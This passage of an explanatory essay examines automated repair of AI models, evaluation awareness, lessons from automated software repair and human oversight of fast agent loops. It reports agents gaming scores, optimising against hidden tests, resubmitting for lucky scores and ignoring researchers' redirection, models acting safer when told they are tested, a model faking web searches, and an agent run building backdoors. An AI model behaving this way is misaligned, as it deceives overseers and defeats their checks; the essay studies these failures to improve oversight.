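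The Petri audits in the August study are exposed to this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both led the conversations and scored them, and the agents whose repairs it checked were also Claude models. If Sonnet doesn't recognise a form of deception, it is unlikely to steer a conversation towards that deception and will pass any instance that appears. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share.

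### A search result is not a failure rate

Developers often also know what share of attacks succeeded before and after the repair. But an adaptive search is designed to return to wherever it has found failures, so, as Zhang and colleagues say of CART, its results do not estimate how common failures are in use. The share of successful attacks can even fall while failures in use become more common. The table shows an invented case in which a repair halves the failures that the search concentrates on but makes the model slightly worse everywhere else.

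| | Share of the search | Share of real use | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat contradictions | 80% | 1% | 40% | 20% |
| All other conversations | 20% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| **Overall, in the search** | | | 32% | 16% |
| **Overall, in real use** | | | 0.5% | 0.7% |

By the search's measure, the problem has halved, but users meet about 40% more failures. The same caution applies to the sharp fall Liang and colleagues found when they attacked their repaired system again, especially since the remaining failures were different in kind.

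OpenAI has compared this sort of evidence with what happened after several releases. One of its standard tests uses real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) covers 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The test correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13, about as often as a coin toss would.

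They instead took a random sample of past conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. This correctly predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases. The difficult prompts are still useful for finding out how a model can fail, but a random sample is much better for estimating how often it will.

### How a held-out test wears out

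A held-out test gives an unbiased estimate because nothing in the pipeline depends on its result. This is no longer true once somebody uses the result to decide what to do next.

A model that fails in 1% of conversations has a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without a failure. If a pipeline tests up to 20 such models this way and ships the first that passes, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the results are independent. A pipeline that tested a new model every week for a year would have a 93% chance of a pass, even if none of the repairs had reduced the failure rate.

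If the developer knows there will be 20 attempts, it can correct for them by limiting each attempt's chance of passing by luck to 5% ÷ 20, or 0.25%. This only doubles the number of clean conversations required, from 300 to 600. But the correction only works if the later models don't depend on the earlier results. If an agent learns which repairs failed and adjusts the next one, the models can gradually come to fit the test's particular questions, as can happen with a validation set used for tuning.

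For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method with the best held-out score, then used it in the Petri audit and in trials on larger models. They therefore describe the held-out benchmark as a validation set for that choice, and Petri as the real test. This choice does not affect their main held-out results, because the leaderboard alone determined which method ranked first.

A pipeline that runs continuously will reuse any fixed test until its results are no longer reliable. Developers can write new questions for each release decision and move the old ones into the development set. They can also limit who sees the results and in how much detail. All of this takes work, and developers will be tempted to use a trusted test one more time.

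### Models that recognise the test

Even a fresh test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently as a result. Models are now fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about where each one came from. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors.

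Tests can be easy to tell apart from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real traffic. It relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. But realistic tests are possible, since it labelled only 5.12% of the simulated conversations built from past traffic as tests.

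Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted, and a model that notices may still behave the same way. OpenAI reports that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence for and against such an effect. In one study, adding remarks about being tested to models' written reasoning, or removing them, had at most a small effect on the models' answers. Another suggests that a model can behave more safely because of what it learned about tests in training, without mentioning a test. If so, a developer can't rule out this behaviour by searching the model's reasoning for such remarks.

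Models can also look less safe in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six of their models did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. A model can apparently fail a test because it has misunderstood what the test is about.

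In a small experiment from November 2026, a model behaved better when told it was being tested, which is the more worrying direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line barely changed the rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose of a test matters more than the mere fact of being tested. Still, a developer with a limit of 10% would have passed Fable 5.2 with the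 added line and failed it without.

Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 leave a similar question open. The company examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether the choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit scores for the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

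### What a pass can justify

The most modest claim is that the repair fixed the known cases. A developer tests this by replaying the recorded failures, preferably several times each, because the model's replies vary. If the Canty conversation originally went wrong in 60% of attempts, an unrepaired model would pass one replay 40% of the time, but five in a row only 1% of the time. Passing every replay is enough to close a bug report, and the same cases can show whether the fault returns in a later version.

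To claim that the repair fixed related cases, a developer needs to test the model on new questions from a source that played no part in the repair. After A3's sycophancy repair, for example, the model came close to the target on A3's own final test but still failed often on an outside benchmark. A pass on outside questions justifies a statement such as "below 1% in conversations of this kind", provided the developer reports how many independent trials were run and how many models took the test before one passed.

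Deciding whether the model is safe to release requires estimating how often it will fail in real use and judging how much harm each failure would do. A 1% chance that it gives up a correct answer about a musician may be tolerable. For detailed help with a biological weapon, a bound of one in a million might not be low enough, and a re-test of ordinary size is far too small to establish even that. Williams and colleagues note that a simulated deployment of one million conversations would also probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. For such failures, developers have to rely on targeted searches and on safeguards outside the model.

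For more common failures, developers can publish their safety claim as a forecast before release and check it afterwards. Williams and colleagues did this check for GPT-5.4, fixing their predictions before they looked at the real figures. Their simulation predicted the rate better than an assumption of no change in only 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better in 8. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate in real use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

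## What happened when software repair was automated?

Programmers automated the repair of ordinary software years before anyone tried it on language models, and they too got repairs that passed every test but were still wrong. Code is much easier to inspect than a model's weights, so researchers could work out exactly what those repairs had done.

Most early systems used a method called generate-and-validate. The system starts with a program that fails at least one test in its test suite, a collection of inputs with known correct outputs. It locates the fault, typically by comparing the lines of code that run during the failing test with those that run during the passing ones. It then generates candidate patches, small changes to the suspicious code. Older systems deleted statements or copied them from elsewhere in the program, while newer ones use a language model to write the change. The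 system runs the test suite on each candidate and keeps the ones that pass.

### How deleting a feature can pass the tests

Suppose an online shop uses this Python function to add up a basket and apply a coupon:

```python
def total(prices, coupon=None):
    amount = sum(prices)
    if coupon is not None:
        amount = amount - amount * coupon["percent"] / 100
    return amount
```

The shop stores an expired coupon as an empty record. A customer who uses one should simply pay full price, but the function crashes because the record has no percentage to look up. The test suite has two tests, and the second one fails:

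```python
assert total([20, 30]) == 50              # no coupon
assert total([20, 30], coupon={}) == 50   # expired coupon
```

A repair system can make both tests pass by deleting the lines that deal with coupons:

```python
def total(prices, coupon=None):
    amount = sum(prices)
    return amount
```

The function no longer crashes, but coupons have stopped working. A correct patch would keep the feature and replace `coupon["percent"]` with `coupon.get("percent", 0)`, which treats a missing percentage as zero. Both patches pass both tests. A third test is needed to distinguish them, checking that a 10% coupon reduces the total to 45. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct only if it fixes the fault.

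GenProg's developers reported that this well-known early system for automated software repair had fixed 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that GenProg had produced correct patches for only 2 of the 105. In 37 of the 55 reported repairs, the patched program didn't give the right output even on the tests. Some of the tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, so a program could pass with the wrong output.

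Of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass the tests properly, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Some of the plausible patches removed critical checks, which introduced new security holes. To show how little GenProg's elaborate search added, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found correct patches for 3 defects and plausible ones for 27, compared with 2 and 18 for GenProg.

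Stronger tests ruled out GenProg's bad patches but didn't help it find correct ones. When Qi and colleagues corrected the tests, added new ones that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that the changes GenProg could make included a correct patch for very few of the defects. A3 had a similar limit with Llama-3.1-8B, where its agent could preserve the model's general ability only by giving up nearly all of the repair.

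Human review had not exposed the problem either. In an earlier study, developers answered questions about how easy GenProg's patches were to maintain. The patches needed less effort than human ones, but code with a feature missing is often easy to maintain. Qi and colleagues point out that nothing in the study indicates whether any of the developers noticed the patches were wrong.

### Do better programmers write better patches?

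Language models write far better patches than GenProg did, and they usually add or change logic instead of deleting it. The standard measure has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, with tests that people screened for fairness. Plausible patches are now a smaller problem, but they still occur.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of these problems. They added tests for code that the existing ones never reached. They also generated patches that looked right but were wrong, and wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best coding agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

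That one-in-five figure may be too high, because a test can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests attached to real code changes often check for one particular solution instead of any valid one. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked 60 patches that the stronger tests had rejected and judged 8 of them correct. For 7 of those 8, the test required a detail that the original problem report didn't mention, such as the name of a helper function. Shen and colleagues also rechecked 30 patches that had passed the stronger tests and found 3 wrong.

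Tests also don't check much of what the people in charge of a project care about. In open-source software, a contributor submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project. The research organisation METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

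That estimate already adjusts for the maintainers' inconsistency. When METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The experiment somewhat disadvantaged the AI agents, because they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which human contributors normally do. The latest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, so the share for current models could well be lower.

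Newer benchmarks try to include maintainers' requirements in the score. *SWE-Gate* (2026) takes its requirements from real review comments. One came from a change to Pydantic, a Python library, that let programmers leave certain extra fields out of the output. An ordinary test checks that the fields disappear, and the added test checks that the library's public data format stays the same, so that programs written for the old version keep working. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses maintainers' criteria and gives zero to any solution that fails an essential one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, chose difficult tasks, so these scores don't measure how often current models fail at routine fixes.

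Some developers now test the scoring program as well. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) checked each of 100 tasks before releasing it. The expert's solution had to get full marks, while the untouched code and a change that did nothing had to get zero. For nearly half of the tasks, the scoring program also had to sort other patches correctly, including valid alternatives, lazy fixes and attempts to trick it. A check like this would have caught the GenProg tests that accepted any output.

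### Who approves an automatic patch?

The largest trial of unattended software repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch security flaws in widely used open-source programs. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, modelling them on old ones. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems ran for about 143 hours and that each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams could not intervene once their systems had started.

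Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). On average, a patch took 45 minutes. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, which raised the share patched from 61% to 68% without any new patches. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. All 11 were for Java programs, although 6 of the real flaws were in C, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The slides also give a cost of about $152 per success, but this isn't the cost of a patch, because a success could be any scored result, including a demonstration that a flaw exists.

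The rules dealt with plausible patches differently in each round. In the semifinal, a system could get credit for a patch only if it had also produced an input that triggered the flaw. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs that all the teams had found, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail. The organisers also checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition, as *PatchIsland* (2026) notes, so passing the automatic tests was not enough.

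Nobody approved patches while the systems ran, but people judged the results before anyone could rely on them. The teams' findings about real flaws went to the maintainers of the affected projects. The scoring also penalized mistakes fairly lightly. Zhang, Park and colleagues report that a system that was right only half the time on a challenge lost just 6% of its points for inaccuracy. A light penalty makes sense in a contest meant to encourage new techniques, but a company that installed such a system's patches automatically would suffer far more from the incorrect ones.

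CodeMender, a software repair system that Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, combines Gemini models with conventional tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. A separate model compares the code before and after a patch to look for unintended changes. Google reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, some of them to programs with millions of lines of code. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, and the projects' maintainers then decided whether to accept it.

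Commercial services have mostly kept a similar arrangement. OpenAI's Aardvark, announced the same month, tries to trigger a suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the program and attaches a proposed patch for a person to review. Anthropic's Claude Code Security, launched in February 2026, requires a developer to approve each fix before it is applied. In Baum and Laux's terms, people are a gate in both services.

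*Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) surveyed reviewers about changes that had already passed a project's automatic checks. For documentation updates, 85.4% were willing to accept a human-written change without further explanation, compared with 66.9% for an AI-written one. Reviewers were also warier of AI-written tests and code clean-ups. But *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes it studied. Some of the merged changes introduced new security warnings, and the public record shows no discussion of them. The two studies covered different people and changes, so they don't contradict each other, but a reviewer's stated caution is weak evidence that a particular patch was checked carefully.

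Agents now write code faster than people can review it, so some teams have added an AI reviewer. Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to the corrected labels. The reviewers could read the code and write and run their own tests. At the highest effort setting tried, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong patches and the smaller Haiku 5.5 accepted 51%. At the lowest setting, they accepted 67% and 78% respectively.

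These figures show what such a gate is worth. By Shen and colleagues' count, about 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests are wrong, or 167 in every 1,000. A reviewer that accepts 45% of them lets 75 through. Across all the models and settings, the reviewers also rejected about 9% of correct patches, which would leave 758 of the 833 good ones. Of the patches that the reviewer accepts, the share that are wrong is then

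75 ÷ (75 + 758) = 9%

The reviewer roughly halves the share of bad patches for about nine cents a review, which is good value but a poor reason to remove the other checks. The labels are also debatable, because for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original problem report may not have required what the failing test checks. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI reviewer check every change, so they had little commercial reason to make such reviewers look bad.

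### Protection after approval

Software companies assume that some bad changes will get past every reviewer, so they also limit the harm that an approved change can do. In a staged release, the company installs the new version on a small share of machines, watches for problems, and then installs it on more. With automatic rollback, a monitoring program restores the old version if a measurement such as the crash rate crosses a set limit. Companies also limit how much any one change can affect, for example by updating one region at a time or running the new code with few permissions so that a fault can't bring down the whole machine.

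Staged release works best against large, obvious faults. Suppose a company has a million machines, of which one in 1,000 crashes on an ordinary day, and it first sends an update to 10,000 of them. If the update crashes every machine, the company loses 10,000 machines instead of a million and knows the reason within minutes. If the update crashes an extra one machine in 5,000, the first stage will show about 12 crashes instead of the usual 10, and nobody would notice because the number normally varies by about 3 from day to day. After the full release there would be 1,200 crashes instead of 1,000, far outside the usual variation of about 32, but by then every machine has the fault.

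The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows what can happen without these protections. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows and regularly sends out small files that describe new kinds of attack. On 19 July, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. An automatic checking program, the Content Validator, had passed the file.

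CrowdStrike's later analysis traced the crash to a miscount. The definition for this type of file listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because earlier files accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the software never had to read it. The file sent on 19 July needed that value, and the software tried to read memory that wasn't there. The validator missed the problem because it checked the file against the definition, which was wrong about how many inputs the software supplied. Loading the file on a single test machine would have been a more independent check, and would very probably have crashed that machine.

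CrowdStrike had relied partly on the validator and partly on the trouble-free record of earlier files of the same type. It sent these files to all customers at once, and even those who delayed new versions of the software could not delay the files. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. But a computer that crashes whenever it starts may never download the correction, so technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Afterwards, CrowdStrike said it would release such files in stages and give customers more control over when they arrived.

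### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 a run of failures hit large organisations within a week. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) connects part of the trouble to a rush to install fixes for serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a language that runs websites around the world. AI tools had helped to find the vulnerabilities, and organisations hurried to fix them before attackers could use them.

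The clearest link is to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, which lost an internal network for classified information on 17 November. The agency said only that this had happened during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in a television interview that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected, and that this was what had happened at the NSA. The AP report gives no other public evidence for this cause, and Clayton's remark does not establish whether a person or an AI had written the patch.

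None of the other failures has such a link to AI. Microsoft 365 went down on 11 November, and two days later a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments, and Apple blamed an internal update for its own failure. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The government and companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

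Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer. The fix seems to have caused no visible trouble until a server upgrade went wrong in November. A staged release, however slow, would have caught the defect only if one of the stages happened to include the conditions that exposed it.

Slow release is also more dangerous for security patches. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use language models to identify the flaw a published patch repairs, and then exploit that flaw. A company that updates 1% of its machines and waits three days leaves the other 99% exposed to anyone who can read the patch. If it updates everything at once, it takes the risk that CrowdStrike took. As AI finds more flaws, companies will face this choice more often, with less time to test each fix. Justin Cappos, a security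 researcher at New York University, told the AP that AI is not as good at creating patches as it is at exploiting flaws. If he is right, automating the search for flaws will add work for the people who still have to check the repairs.

### How far does the comparison with models go?

A reviewer can read a code patch. The human-written patches in METR's study changed about 17 lines on average. The typical solution in Pigott's harder tasks runs to 471 lines, but an engineer can still go through them and ask what each one does. Fine-tuning slightly changes a very large number of weights, and no reviewer can tell what a weight is for by looking at it. People can read the training examples, but the examples don't reveal everything the model will learn from them, as the side effects of Ma and colleagues' sycophancy repair showed.

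Code patches also tend to have local effects. If nothing else in the shop's program uses the coupon function, changing it can't affect the search page. A model has no such boundaries, which is why instruction-following fell after all ten of Chen and colleagues' repairs, though none was meant to affect it. In large programs, a patch can still break other code, as the maintainers found with AI patches. But a programmer can usually trace how the damage spread, which nobody can do reliably for a retrained model.

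A bad change is sometimes easier to reverse in a model than in ordinary software. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch every user back to the old version without touching their computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. CrowdStrike could not do that for machines that no longer started. But a company can't recall weights it has released for anyone to download. It is also hard to undo just one of several repairs to a model. A programmer can often remove the third of ten patches and keep the rest. To undo the third of ten rounds of fine-tuning, a developer would normally have to go back to the version from the second round and repeat the last seven.

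The filter rules in Slater's system are more like ordinary code in this respect, because an operator can switch off one rule and keep the rest. Slater could also put the same filter in front of three other model families without redesigning it, whereas a repair made to one model's weights applies only to that model.

The biggest difference may be how clearly a repair can be defined. The AI Cyber Challenge mostly dealt with flaws that an input could expose by making the program crash or behave abnormally, which software can check for. Sycophancy is more like the changes that METR's maintainers argued over. Whether the model in the Canty example should change its answer depends on what evidence the user offers, and sensible people could disagree about what evidence is enough. So although the AI Cyber Challenge is the most impressive result in automatic software repair, it is probably a poor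 guide to how well the same approach will work on a model's character.

Monitoring software can also count crashes and roll back an update in minutes without anyone knowing what went wrong. But a model that flatters people produces normal-looking replies at normal speed, and some users will rate them highly. The small group that tried OpenAI's April 2025 update seemed to like it, so a rollback rule based on their ratings would have kept it. A rollback rule for a model therefore must measure the particular harm, which someone must have anticipated.

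Several methods from software repair would still carry over to models. Kali showed how well a system could score by deleting features, and a developer could set a similar baseline for a safety benchmark by scoring a model trained only to refuse more often. If an elaborate repair barely beats that model, it has probably achieved little beyond more refusals. Developers could also test their evaluators, as Pigott tested the scoring programs, by checking that an unchanged model, a model trained on the test's format and one that refuses nearly everything all score poorly. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, a patch had to withstand every team's attacks. The same rule would work for models if developers tested each repair against failures that other companies had found.

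## Can people oversee a loop that works faster than they can read?

Most of the safeguards discussed so far give people more to read, such as transcripts that the judge passed, training examples, or the code for a new method. An automated loop produces this material quickly. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up and tested 1,601 methods. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take one person about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

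Whoever runs such a loop usually has the authority to stop it, but using that authority well also takes knowledge, time and an incentive. Suppose a researcher supervises an overnight run that retrains the model from the Canty example, and can cancel it. The researcher needs enough knowledge to recognise that a certain training set would teach the model to ignore all corrections. They need time to find that training set, because it may be one of 200. They also need an incentive to cancel, which will be weak if the company counts finished repairs and never asks who approved them. A company can grant authority through a policy, but knowledge, time and incentive depend on its training, its staffing and what it rewards.

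Reviewers at one software company kept their authority over code changes but had much less time to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The number of changes that a typical reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled.

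The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the thinner review caused no obvious drop in quality. This is evidence that some of the lost review was unnecessary, but the researchers caution that reversals are a coarse measure that can miss defects and incidents. The company measured success by merged pull requests, which couldn't show the loss of review.

### Bainbridge's ironies

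Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of computer-controlled industrial plants automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to human operators. The operators usually have to watch for trouble and take over when it comes, and automation makes both tasks harder.

Taking over is harder because skills fade without practice, and an operator who steps in during a fault needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same knowledge. Watching is harder because even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to keep them attentive,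 but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't check them in real time and can only judge whether the results look broadly acceptable. Bainbridge argued that if people must check the details, the computer has to use methods they understand and work at a rate they can follow, even when that is less efficient.

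This describes automated alignment research fairly well. The people best able to judge a new training method learned to do so by running experiments, which the agents now do. However, AI developers can usually pause a training run on an unreleased model for a few days, whereas some faults in a plant leave only seconds to respond and an aircraft can't be switched off in flight. Bainbridge advised that processes that can be stopped with little loss should stop automatically when something goes wrong, and most AI developers could follow that advice.

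### How well do people check AI work?

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People follow bad advice, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls an error of commission, or they overlook a problem that the machine did not flag, an error of omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

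But automation bias doesn't appear in every study. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, and studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it. Researchers who review their own pipeline are more like these experts, so they may be less prone to the bias as long as they have a reason to be careful.

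An experiment from October 2026 comes closer to the work of supervising an agent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a planted defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 planted defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

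Carelessness doesn't explain most of the failures. The table shows how far participants got.

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two without going through all these stages. The biggest loss came from people who checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example was unlikely to reveal this, but a single test with a charge and an equal refund would have.

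Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People also seemed to become less careful after the agent succeeded. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure is tentative because it comes from only six people, but it matters for loops that mostly behave well, as in the August study, where there were about 40 honest methods for every confirmed attempt at cheating.

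Participants said the tasks felt low-stakes, and some said they would have checked more carefully at work. This weakness is common in research on oversight, most of which either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026).

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs automated research loops, published three case studies of its researchers' attempts to understand their own runs. In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of the metric used to score them. They submitted their findings as pull requests, and the system scored each one on a hidden test and posted the result to a leaderboard. A run usually lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred pull requests, roughly one every five minutes.

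Besides the volume, the agents' language became steadily harder to follow as a run went on. One agent wrote that its pull request "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". To find out what the agents were trying to do, the team used "check-ins". The software copies an agent's conversation partway through the run and asks the copy what its goal is, and whether it would act differently if there were no competition. A judge model then scores how closely the agent's stated goal and actual behaviour match what the researcher wanted.

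In the first case, the agents had to teach a model bundles of linked concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in whichever was missing. The score rose steadily, and a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor, and another had started optimising directly against the hidden test. A third had submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row to try to get a lucky score. None of this spoiled the run as a whole, so the researcher's overall verdict was defensible, but it was wrong about what the agents had been doing.

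The second run went best, though by accident. The task was to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) that would survive later fine-tuning. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once, then devised harder tests of their own and found a method that worked. A repeat of the run went much the same way. Arcadia Impact's explanation is that once the agents could no longer raise their score, they were free to pursue the task's purpose. This is plausible, but it rests on one task. It also means that the researchers' metric did not measure what they wanted, and the agents happened to make up for it.

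In the third run, the metric did not capture the intent of the task at all. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and language models judged the drafts. The agents soon noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because they were resubmitting it and waiting for a better score. The researchers told them to try something new, changed the scoring weights, and finally gave them a draft that a person had been writing. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting. They put their original instruction to maximise the score ahead of everything the researchers said later. The researchers could still have shut the run down, but their attempts to redirect it achieved almost nothing.

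When the team repeated this run with a different Claude model, the researcher made the opposite mistake and dismissed it as a failure. Check-ins showed stretches of real work. One agent, restarted with a fresh memory, stopped resubmitting and gathered data from an online forum. When it lost first place, it went back to chasing the score.

A handful of runs is too few to show how often reviewers misjudge a loop. The agents in the third task were also instructed to argue for a particular conclusion, which Arcadia Impact thinks may have encouraged them to cheat. Check-ins rely on the agent's own account, and an agent could lie, especially since it could infer from the question about competition which answer would worry the researcher. Still, the reviewers were specialists reading about their own experiments, and they formed wrong impressions of both good and bad behaviour. Arcadia Impact suspects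 that a researcher with a fixed idea of how a run went will ask an AI to search the logs for whatever they already expect to find.

### Making the work easier to read

Chen and colleagues approached the same problem by requiring each agent to write a locked "mini-paper" before training. It had to give the motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and how the agent would build it, and the training settings. The monitor that compared the paper with the code also rejected papers that left out any detail needed to repeat the work. A reviewer can therefore read the paper instead of the code.

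Some of the papers are fairly readable. One sycophancy method, which would suit the Canty case, trains the model to prefer sticking to its answer over giving way when a user objects. The paper on the best method against deception, "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", is harder to follow, and an expert would probably need well over ten minutes to work out what the method does. For all ten failures, the methods became more complex as the run went on. But among methods from the same stage of a run, greater complexity was only weakly linked to higher scores, or was even linked to lower ones, so a developer might be able to insist on simpler methods without lowering scores much.

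The methods are easier to read when many of them are alike. For sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach, so a reviewer who understands one can concentrate on how the others differ.

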